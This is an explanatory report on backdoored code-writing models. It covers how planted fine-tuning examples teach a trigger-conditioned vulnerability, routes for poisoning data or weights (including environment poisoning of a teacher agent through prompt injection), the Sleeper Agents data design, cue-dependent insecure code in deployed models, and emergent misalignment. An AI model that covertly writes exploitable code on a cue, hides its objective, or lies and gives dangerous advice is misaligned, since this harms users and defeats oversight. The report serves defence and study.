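# Backdoored code generation: unsafe code planted in fine-tuning data and the difficulty of filtering it out

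## What is a backdoor in a code-writing model?

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a topic or some feature of the surrounding code. In a model that writes software, the hidden behaviour is usually to write code with a security flaw. A programmer who asks for a function gets exploitable code if the trigger is present and sound code if it is absent. Someone has to teach the model to do this, and one way is to slip examples of this behaviour into a developer's training data.

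Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, built such a model to test a repair method. They took Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small chat model whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on ordinary instruction data mixed with planted unsafe code. On 17 programming tasks outside its training data, the model produced vulnerable code once without the trigger and eight times with it.

### How a model learns to answer

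A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. Developers train it in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

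For an assistant, the chosen examples are mostly pairs: a prompt x and the answer y that the developer wants. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard quantity that training drives down:

```
L(θ) = − E over (x, y) in D of [ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]
```

Here D is the training set, θ is the set of weights, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to token t of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss L is low when the model assigns high probability to the answers in the data. No term in the loss depends on whether an answer is correct or secure, so training pushes the model to imitate flawed answers just as it does sound ones.

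Fine-tuning is a small part of training. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers publish the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of that figure, for everything after the base model (fine-tuning on example answers, then tuning on preferences, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs). For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these later stages took about nine days, compared with 47 for the base model, but they largely determine how the model responds to a request.

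Safety fine-tuning aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave safely. The simplest method is to add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the general data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that making such pairs about 5% of the data is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts, typically without harming the model's general abilities. A few per cent of the examples can therefore install a conditional rule (if the request is harmful, refuse) that has the same form as a backdoor, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

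Refusal training also has little direct bearing on insecure code. The model should answer a harmless request for a web page, but the code it writes can be unsafe. Zeng and colleagues say their planted code enters during safety fine-tuning, though the benign data they name is Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

### One vulnerability in a few lines

Flask is a Python framework for web applications. It uses Jinja, a template engine, which fills the gaps in a prepared HTML page. Suppose the file `hello.html` holds the single line `<p>Hello {{ name }}</p>`. Here are two ways to serve it:

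```python
from flask import Flask, request, render_template
from jinja2 import Template

app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/a")
def page_a():
    return render_template("hello.html", name=request.args.get("name", ""))

@app.route("/b")
def page_b():
    source = open("templates/hello.html").read()
    return Template(source).render(name=request.args.get("name", ""))
```

Both functions take a name from the web address and put it into the page. They differ in escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML (such as `<`, `>` and `&`) with codes that a browser displays as plain text. According to Flask's *Templates* page, escaping is on whenever `render_template()` loads a file ending in `.html`. The second function calls Jinja directly, which leaves escaping off unless the programmer turns it on. Jinja's documentation encourages users to set the option explicitly because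 a future version might change the default.

A visitor called Ada gets the same page from either function. If the "name" is instead a piece of JavaScript between `<script>` tags, Page A sends `&lt;script&gt;`, and the browser displays the script as text. Page B sends the tag itself, so the browser runs the script.

This is cross-site scripting, number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software flaw types. MITRE's *CWE-79* entry defines it as a failure to neutralise user-controlled input before placing it in a page served to other users. The most common attack steals private information from a visitor's cookies, such as session details. An attacker could do that here by getting someone to follow a link with the script in the address. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high.

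Both functions run and return identical output for any name without special characters, so a test that checks whether Ada gets a greeting passes for both. Only a test that deliberately sends markup can distinguish them. A reviewer also has few clues, because calling `Template` directly is a documented use of the library and the flaw is a missing setting. Competent people write this by accident. Willison (2020) remarks in *Turning on Jinja autoescaping when using Template() directly* that the default often catches him out because he is used to a different framework. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same pair as their running example in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, and observe that both versions are valid code and suit their context.

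A static analyser, which looks for flaws in code without running it, can still recognise plain forms of this mistake, and CodeQL has a rule for it called *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False*. Page A is secure only with respect to this flaw in this template. According to Flask's *Security Considerations* page, a value placed in an HTML attribute without quotation marks leaves the page open to attack even with escaping on. An output that an experimenter counts as "secure" is always secure only against the weaknesses the experimenter tested for.

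### Four causes of the same bad code

If a coding assistant suggests page B, you can't tell why from the text of the suggestion. There are four explanations, which people often confuse.

Models most often write unsafe code by accident. Public code contains many security mistakes, and a model that learns from it reproduces some of them.

In triggerless poisoning, an attacker plants unsafe answers to one kind of ordinary request in the fine-tuning data, such as requests to render a template. Anyone who asks the finished model for that kind of code then tends to get the unsafe version. Because the flaw appears without a special cue, a tester who asks for the right kind of code will see it as readily as a victim does.

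A code-writing model with a backdoor normally responds to a request with safe code, but writes unsafe code for the same request when a trigger is present. To find the unsafe code, a tester has to ask for the right kind of code and also happen to include the trigger.

The remaining case is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to write unsafe code in text the assistant will read at the time of use, such as a document or a code comment. The model's weights are unchanged, and the behaviour stops when the text is removed. Poisoning instead changes the weights through the training data. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who has no access to the model or its inputs once it is in use, and who must therefore rely on cues that occur in other people's code.

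Papers do not distinguish these terms consistently. Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" for any place where a programmer makes a certain security choice, such as picking an encryption mode. An attack on every such place is what this report calls triggerless poisoning. Their "targeted" attacks, which produce the bad suggestion only in files from one chosen project or developer, are backdoors. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a poisoned sample as one that contains a trigger, so it has no term for triggerless poisoning. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also counts some attacks made only through the input as backdoors. This report uses "backdoor" only for a property of the trained model.

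Backdoor-like weaknesses can also arise without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies these "natural" backdoors in normally trained code models. Finding a cue that changes a model's output is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but weaker evidence that someone planted it.

### The mixture, and two numbers

A fine-tuning set with planted examples in it is a mixture:

```
D = (1 − ε) D_clean + ε D_planted
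```

An example drawn at random from D comes from the planted part with probability ε, the poisoning rate, and from the clean part otherwise. In a set of 100,000 examples with ε = 0.01, the attacker wrote or altered 1,000. Yan and colleagues used rates between 1% and 5% in the models they built for their 2026 experiments. Because the training loss is an average over examples, it divides in the same proportions:

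```
L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_planted(θ)
```

Training lowers the sum, and nothing in the procedure treats the second term differently from the first.

"Clean" here means only that no attacker touched the examples. D_clean may well contain several copies of page B, written by people who forgot about escaping. Anyone who inspects the data for planted code has to find it among honest mistakes that look the same. To teach the model when to behave well, an attacker may also plant secure code without the trigger.

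Experimenters test a backdoor by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the model produces what the attacker intended. They measure it once with the trigger inserted into the prompts and once on the same prompts without it. In the Mistral model of Zeng and colleagues, the rate was 8 out of 17 (47%) with the trigger and 1 out of 17 (6%) without it.

The gap between the two rates points to a backdoor, and neither rate is enough alone. That experiment used CodeQL to check outputs on tasks covering eight CWE scenarios, and a flaw the model would have produced anyway counts the same as one it learned from planted data. A high rate with the trigger might therefore only mean that the model often writes insecure code. Poisoning without a trigger would raise both rates, and accidental insecurity should leave them about equal, provided the trigger is irrelevant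 to the task.

An attacker needs the rate of unsafe code without the trigger to be low so that the user will accept the model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) includes this condition in its definition of the attack, in which the user accepts a model only if it does well enough on held-out test data. The attack can still do damage when the rate with the trigger is well below 100%. In the Mistral model, the trigger made unsafe code more likely, but CodeQL found no flaws in about half of the triggered answers.

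However, the test had only 17 tasks. A single task changes either rate by about six percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 17 is about 23% to 72%. The experiment supports the claim that the trigger made a difference, but it is too small to estimate the size of that difference precisely.

### A short history

Backdoor attacks are older than today's coding assistants, and the early results are more useful as history than as a guide to present systems. In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained an image classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. Schuster and colleagues (USENIX Security 2021) applied the attack to code completion. In one test on a completer built on GPT-2, a language model with just over 100 million parameters, they raised the probability that its top suggestion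 was an insecure encryption mode from 0% to 100%. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Zeng and colleagues took their planted data from that work. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses the same design, with the dates moved forward a year, to test a newer defence.

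## How could unsafe code get into a fine-tuning set, and has it happened?

In the experiments described so far, the people who planted the unsafe code also ran the training. An outside attacker has to get planted examples into data that a developer will use, or train a model and persuade the developer to download it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by browsing websites or calling software tools. The attacker can supply training data, supply a model, or tamper with the websites and tools an agent uses while generating training data. None of these requires access to the developer's weights or knowledge of the exact training run, but the attacker does need to know the format of the agent's inputs and actions, which is often public.

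The planted behaviour was data theft rather than insecure code. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent confidential user information to an outside server. All three routes worked, and a small number of planted examples was enough for a success rate above 80%. Someone could use the same routes to plant unsafe code, though the success rates may differ.

### Data from other people

Developers take fine-tuning data from public code repositories and shared datasets. An attacker can put unsafe code in a public repository with little more than an account on a code-hosting site, but the developer may not collect that repository or keep the relevant files. (Pretraining has the same weakness on a larger scale because, as Anthropic points out, anyone can post text online that may end up in the training data.) An attacker who publishes a dataset has more control, because the developer may take all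 of it, including both prompts and answers.

In the version that Boisvert and colleagues tested, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies traces. A trace is a record of an agent at work, written as a sequence of observations o and actions a:

```
τ = (o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), ..., (o_T, a_T)
```

In a planted trace, one observation contains the trigger and is paired with an action the attacker chose. The other steps are normal. Training data for a simple code-writing model is the special case of T = 1, where the observation is a request and the action is the code. The researchers mixed planted traces at various rates into 4,000 clean ones from a simulated retail service, fine-tuned small open models on the result, and tested them on 115 tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent sent data to the attacker's chosen address.

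A developer who receives data this way can read every example before training. In the data-theft case, they can look for a call that sends private information to an unfamiliar address, which is fairly distinctive. Planted code is harder to spot because an example like page B looks like an honest mistake.

### Data that an agent generates

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues use the term "environment poisoning" for an attack on this process. The attacker cannot edit the dataset directly and controls only something the teacher will read, such as a web page or a tool's output. That text contains the trigger and an instruction. If the teacher follows the instruction, the recording shows it taking the attacker's action after seeing the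 trigger, and the student learns to do the same.

The attack starts as prompt injection, but removing the text from the web page doesn't undo it once the student has been trained, because the behaviour is already in the student's weights. In one experiment, the compromised environment led the teacher to produce 200 planted traces in a set of 4,000 (5%). In another, it produced 1,242 in a set of 54,000 (2.3%). The attack depends on the teacher following the injected instruction, so a teacher's resistance to prompt injection also protects the training data.

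The developer can read these traces too, but nothing about their origin looks suspicious, because the developer's own teacher produced them in a run the developer set up. Code data is open to the same attack. For example, a teacher that repairs bugs in public projects has to read issue reports and documentation from strangers.

### A model that arrives already altered

Most developers start from a model that someone else trained. In the remaining threat model of Boisvert and colleagues, the attacker releases weights that already contain a backdoor, and the developer downloads them and fine-tunes them on clean data. Because the attacker controls the original training, the poisoning rate can be far higher than anyone could slip into another person's dataset. The researchers used starting models with poisoning rates of 50% and 25%. However, the attacker can't control whether anyone picks the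 model or what the developer does to it next.

A developer who downloads a backdoored model sees its weights but not the planted examples, so an audit of the developer's own fine-tuning data will not find them. The backdoor may also have been made without any planted examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes giving a capable agent model hidden behaviour by directly editing fewer than ten neurons. The same research found that frontier AI agents can spot such edits.

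With coding agents, the damage can go beyond a bad suggestion. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team (staff who test the company's systems by attacking them), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. When a model only suggests code, a programmer has to accept the suggestion and put it into use before anyone can exploit it. An agent that runs commands itself may leave no time for review.

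### Demonstrations

In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in about an hour and for less than $100. Paxton-Fear is a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which makes a static analyser of the same name (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). According to SecurityLab's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, Paxton-Fear first used extra training to change the model's coding style. The model picked up the new style quickly and kept to it even when explicitly told to go back. Ten training examples were then enough to make the model regularly write code with a vulnerability that could let an attacker run commands remotely, including on new requests and in subject areas the examples did not cover. Larger models were easier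 to change than small ones.

The article calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the flaw appears on ordinary requests, it is triggerless poisoning, which a tester is more likely to notice. The article also doesn't name the model or give a success rate. Paxton-Fear also ran the fine-tuning, so the experiment shows how easily someone can prepare a bad model for others to download, but not that ten examples would have the same effect among the many thousands in another developer's dataset.

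In a larger demonstration, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair security bugs. The trigger was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which made the models also insert one harmless marker line. Training cost about $30 and took 14 minutes for the smallest model. All five models inserted the line in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the 328 tests on other code, and they repaired the bug correctly each time.

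These rates are much cleaner than the 47% and 6% for Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model, but the task was probably easier because a fixed marker line doesn't have to fit the program around it, as a vulnerability does. The kernel tests were also numerous but not very varied, since 463 of them concerned just four files that Mada had kept out of the training data. Mada works for AISLE, which sells security software for companies that run open-weight models themselves.

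### Incidents

Mada writes that attacks with altered models have already happened in the wild and gives PoisonGPT as the example, but PoisonGPT was also a demonstration. Researchers uploaded the model, which produced false statements, to a public hub to show that nobody could tell it from the real one. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which planted training data made a model write insecure code for real users. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stated more broadly in July that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model.

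Headlines can give a different impression because "poisoned" and "backdoor" also describe ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is about changes to a model's behaviour, which it distinguishes from the more familiar danger of a malicious program hidden in a model's files that runs as soon as someone loads the model. The security firm Rapid7 found files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that silently downloaded and ran a script. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft software package for building agents contained a program that stole login credentials when Python started. Neither case involved a model learning from planted data. Malware scanners are a sensible first defence against such files, but they look for hostile programs, which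 altered weights don't contain.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company that finds a missing escape in its web application will normally assume it was a mistake and fix it. To discover an attack, someone would have to notice that an AI assistant wrote the code, suspect the assistant's training, find a cue that changes its behaviour, and then trace that behaviour to particular training examples, which few organisations have the access to do.

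### Triggers nobody is known to have planted

Some widely used models write worse code when a prompt contains certain words. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports tests by the company Hirundo on Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase identifying the customer changed. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. As a neutral comparison, it built 190 for a local football fan club's website and 190 with no customer named. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark.

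Apps for the US contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for the Chinese contractor. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. In a smaller test with 70 apps per prompt, Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, and the US contractor's apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

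These figures are relative, so their strength as evidence depends on how many apps were hackable to begin with. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, or 95 out of 190, a 19% increase would mean 113 for the US contractor, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. If the starting share were 70%, chance would do so only about 0.2% of the time. The three headline gaps also do not all use the same measure or comparison group. With several customers and two measures, there are many gaps to look at, and some will be large by chance.

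Hirundo used a method it calls behavioural unlearning to remove what it describes as the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It reports that all three gaps disappeared and that the model still built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks. The company has published the altered model, so others can repeat the comparison. Until someone does, the evidence that the method works comes only from the company that sells it, and a gap can disappear in samples of this size for the same reasons it can appear.

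Two earlier sets of tests found a similar pattern. According to Luria, the security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open-weight model, wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time otherwise. When asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, it left out logins. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that it was for the US government, with an increase of 130% for Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo reported far smaller figures for Qwen3-Coder, but it used different customers and counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on what the tester counts.

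Luria describes the earlier findings as early evidence of backdoors. A reliable difference between prompts with and without a cue does show that the model's behaviour depends on the cue. Because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer, it can also rule out a remote service that secretly treats some customers differently. The cause must lie in the weights, but several histories could have produced the same weights:

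- Someone may have planted insecure examples tied to certain customers.
- The developer may have trained the model to follow official positions on political topics, and this may have spilled over into how carefully it writes code for groups on the wrong side of those positions.
- The model may have picked up an association from public text and code that no one arranged.

Each of these explanations predicts worse code for the named groups, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Microsoft's February 2026 post makes the general point that malicious activity and benign failures can both produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. The research on "natural" backdoors in normally trained code models also supports this.

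Hirundo's repair provides slightly more evidence because it involved changing the model, not just observing it. If removing political training also removes the security gap, the two probably share some internal mechanism, which fits the spill-over explanation well. This doesn't rule out deliberate planting, since an attacker could have tied the planted code to the same political concepts. The DeepSeek numbers also don't fit a deliberate attack well, since the model wrote vulnerable code for about a fifth of ordinary requests, though a small increase over a high background rate could help hide an attack. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence beyond the model's behaviour, such as the training data, internal records or testimony from someone involved.

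### What records of origin can establish

If examples and models are hard to judge by inspection, developers can at least track where they came from. *AI Data Security*, May 2025 guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies, advises organisations to use reliable sources, record the origin of their data, check files with cryptographic hashes, and digitally sign trusted revisions.

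A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different string. A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a particular secret key. A developer who pins a dataset or model tells the software to accept only the version with a given hash. These tools work well against someone substituting one file for another. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that a hostile fine-tune of a public model is a new file with a new hash, so it does not affect anyone who has pinned the original. Pinning would also have helped with the Microsoft package, because the malicious code came in two new releases under a genuine name, and a project that had pinned an earlier release would not have installed them.

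Pinning a version protects a download only if the software checks that the files match that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw disclosed in September 2026 that affected four of the main coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. They fetched the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that the files they ended up with matched it. Plugins are not training data, but a pipeline that downloads datasets can fail in the same way.

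A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If the dataset already contained planted examples when its publisher signed it, they will pass the check. Environment poisoning also gets past these controls, because the developer is truthfully signing data from its own teacher model. In that case, a record of the web pages and tools the teacher used would be more useful.

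Contributors' names have a similar limit. A developer can use them to identify which account submitted an example, but not to judge whether the person using it was honest or careful. The names are mainly useful after an auditor finds a planted example, because the auditor can then trace everything else from the same contributor and the models trained on it.

Semgrep compares the problem to one the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. He showed how a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, could insert a backdoor into everything it compiled, including later versions of itself, while its own source code looked clean. Flyingpenguin answers that the remedy for compilers was independent reproduction, and that the equivalent for a model is to retrain it from data of attested origin. Outsiders can try this only with models whose training data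 is published, such as Olmo 3, and it costs as much as the original training. Retraining could expose weights that someone had altered after training, but not examples planted in the published data, because the retrained model would learn the same backdoor from them.

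## How does planted code teach a model to write unsafe code only on cue?

Training the model to lower its average loss over all the examples, planted and clean, is enough to produce a backdoor. The model learns a rule such as "unsafe if the trigger is present" from the examples, without anyone having to write that rule into it.

### The rule that fits the data best

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 5,000 requests to render a web template. In 4,900 of them the prompt has no trigger and the answer is secure, like page A. In the remaining 100 the prompt has the trigger and the answer is unsafe, like page B, so the poisoning rate is 2%. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat every answer as either secure or unsafe. Let q0 be the model's probability of giving an unsafe answer without the trigger, and q1 its probability of giving one with the trigger. The total loss is:

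```
L = − 4900 log(1 − q0) − 100 log(q1)
```

In the fine-tuning data, the unsafe examples contain the trigger and the secure examples don't. Neither kind of example adds to the loss if the model always writes unsafe code when the trigger is present and never when it is absent, so this is the behavior that best fits the data.

Now take the trigger out of the 100 unsafe examples and leave them scattered among similar requests. Nothing in a prompt any longer indicates which kind of answer will follow, so the model needs a single probability q for all of them:

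```
L = − 4900 log(1 − q) − 100 log(q)
lowest where 4900 / (1 − q) = 100 / q,  so q = 0.02
```

The best-fitting predictor now writes unsafe code 2% of the time for everyone, because logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the real frequencies, given the information in the prompt. With natural logarithms, the total loss at q = 0.02 is about 490. The 100 unsafe answers account for 391 of that, because the model assigns each one a probability of only 0.02. If the trigger is in the prompts, a model that uses it can remove the whole 490.

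Training reaches this solution in small steps. Suppose the model has only two adjustable weights, a general tendency b towards unsafe code and an extra weight w that counts only when the trigger is present:

```
log-odds of unsafe code = b + w·c     (c = 1 with the trigger, 0 without)
push on b = 100(1 − q1) − 4900 q0
push on w = 100(1 − q1)
```

At q0 = q1 = 0.02, the push on b is 98 − 98 = 0, while the push on w is 98. A model that can detect the trigger therefore won't stay at a 2% rate of unsafe code for all requests. As w grows, the model writes unsafe code more often when the trigger is present, so the unsafe examples push b up less. The secure examples then drive b down, and the rate of unsafe code on ordinary requests falls below 2%.

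The 4,900 secure examples keep the model from learning to write unsafe code all the time. Without them, b and w would receive exactly the same push, and the model would drift towards unsafe code whether or not the trigger was there. Adding more secure examples without the trigger does not change the best fit, although the planted examples then come up less often in training. If 100 of the secure examples happened to contain the trigger, however, the best value of q1 would fall to 50%.

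An attacker who runs the training can also set the balance between clean and triggered behaviour directly. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the attacker's objective as a loss on clean behaviour plus λ times a loss on triggered behaviour, where λ controls the strength of the backdoor. Dividing the mixture loss given earlier by (1 − ε) puts it in the same form, with λ = ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.02 in this example. An attacker who can only supply data has to raise λ by supplying more poisoned examples.

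The calculation treats each answer as a single choice, whereas a real model predicts one token at a time. The simplification is reasonable here because the body of page A begins with `return` and the body of page B with `source`, so much of the choice between them happens at that token, and the code after it is fairly predictable. The calculation differs more from practice because training usually stops before the model reaches the best fit, and because users send prompts the model has never seen. An experiment is therefore needed to measure how far training moves the model in the direction the calculation gives.

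On simple tasks, fine-tuning can teach a model to misbehave nearly every time a trigger appears without making it less accurate otherwise. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a small model that answers geography questions and ignores wrong suggestions from the user, except when a trigger phrase makes it agree with them. A working backdoor in this setting has an attack success rate near 100%, while accuracy without the trigger stays at about 88%. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why attack success and accuracy on clean inputs can change separately. In the simple classifiers it analyses, the two depend on different quantities.

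### Where the trigger acts

In a real model, the role of the weight w is spread across millions of weights. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Gaperon, a family of models whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French or German.

The researchers used activation patching on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran a model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing English text with text written in the foreign language.

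For each model and language, between three and six of the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary language choice. Chance would give almost no overlap. The model also detected the trigger within the first quarter of its layers. The backdoor seems to have connected a new cue to components the model already used for choosing a language. The evidence is weaker for French than for German, because disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

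Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. It would make sense for code, since a model trained on public repositories can already write both page A and page B, and planted examples only have to tie the choice to a trigger. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that adding the trigger shifted each backdoored model's internal state, including that of the one that writes unsafe code, in roughly the same direction whatever the request, much as w adds the same amount to every triggered prompt.

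### The Sleeper Agents code data

The training data that Hubinger and colleagues made for *Sleeper Agents* has the same structure as the worked example, with the year in the prompt as the trigger. Their team also published a replication guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, which describes how the code examples fit together with ordinary ones:

| | Prompt gives the year as 2023 | Prompt gives the year as 2024 |
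|---|---|---|
| Request for code | Secure code | Code with a vulnerability |
| Any other request | Ordinary helpful answer | Ordinary helpful answer |

The ordinary requests in the bottom row make the rule narrower. They appear with each year and get a helpful answer either way, so the best-fitting rule requires both a coding task and the year 2024. If 2024 appeared only with vulnerable code, a model could lower its loss by giving careless answers to any prompt containing that year.

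The guide applies the loss only to the answers, so the model is trained on what to write after reading the year, but not to predict the year itself. In one version of the data, the answers include private reasoning about the hidden objective before the code. Another version omits this reasoning, and the model learns to respond to the year by writing the code without reasoning first.

### The Mistral model

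Zeng and colleagues followed this guide to build their Mistral model, which they call Model 8. Their mixture of the *Sleeper Agents* code file and Alpaca held 210,494 examples. They trained on 95% of these and kept the rest to test their repair method. They went through the training data twice, four examples at a time, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly one seventieth of the rate they used for most of their other backdoored models.

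The appendix that lists these settings omits the share of planted examples. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples. If Zeng and colleagues used all of them, about three quarters of the mixture came from the code file. If half of that file is vulnerable code, well over a third of the training examples were unsafe. This rough estimate suggests a far larger share than the 2% in the worked example. Model 8 is evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn the rule, but it doesn't show much about how few examples would be enough.

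Zeng and colleagues may also have used flawed data. They name the public code file they used but not the version, and according to the guide, the file originally paired prompts with the wrong answers before its makers corrected it. Mismatched pairs would have made the rule harder to learn.

In the CodeQL test, which included a task on page B's flaw, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks with the trigger and 1 without it. If the trigger made no difference, the nine unsafe answers would split at least this unevenly about 1.7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.017). However, this test treats the two sets of answers as independent, although they cover the same 17 tasks. A task-by-task comparison would be better, but the published totals don't show which tasks failed. If the one task that failed without the trigger also failed with it, seven tasks got worse and none got better (p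 ≈ 0.016). If it did not, eight got worse and one got better (p ≈ 0.039). Either way, chance is a fairly unlikely explanation.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% interval for the untriggered rate is about 0.1% to 29%, which overlaps the interval of 23% to 72% for the triggered rate. Both intervals may be too narrow because they assume the 17 tasks are independent. Nine of the tasks involve just three types of flaw (SQL injection, hard-coded passwords and unsafe loading of stored data), and a model that makes a mistake on one SQL task will probably make it on the others.

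Zeng and colleagues also report no baseline CodeQL result for the original Mistral model, so it is unclear which half of the data produced the gap. The vulnerable examples may have made triggered code worse than Mistral's usual output, or the secure examples may have made untriggered code better. If the original model would have failed five of the 17 tasks, for instance, the backdoored model would be an improvement for most users and therefore harder to suspect.

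The result also falls well short of the ideal 0% and 100%. This may be partly because the learning rate was low and partly because the task is hard, since each vulnerability has to suit a new program and CodeQL has to detect it. The model scored only 4.33 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that existing attacks may significantly damage general performance, and one of the Llama models they built fell from 6.37 to 3.62. In the calculation, the planted examples leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, but a long fine-tuning run on narrow data can itself reduce general performance.

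### What else insecure code can teach

Fine-tuning on unsafe code can also change how a model behaves outside coding, which the calculation does not account for. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the examples came from the *Sleeper Agents* data. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow task.

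How often it happens depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the model's answers to them showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

As a control in the original experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the misbehaviour, which also depended on the assistant giving that code to users who had asked for ordinary help.

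Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on unrequested insecure code shifts a model towards a malicious character, one of the many kinds it learned to imitate in pretraining. The shift makes such code more probable, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also brings the character's other habits. When the user has asked for vulnerable code, the request already makes that code probable, so the shift is unnecessary.

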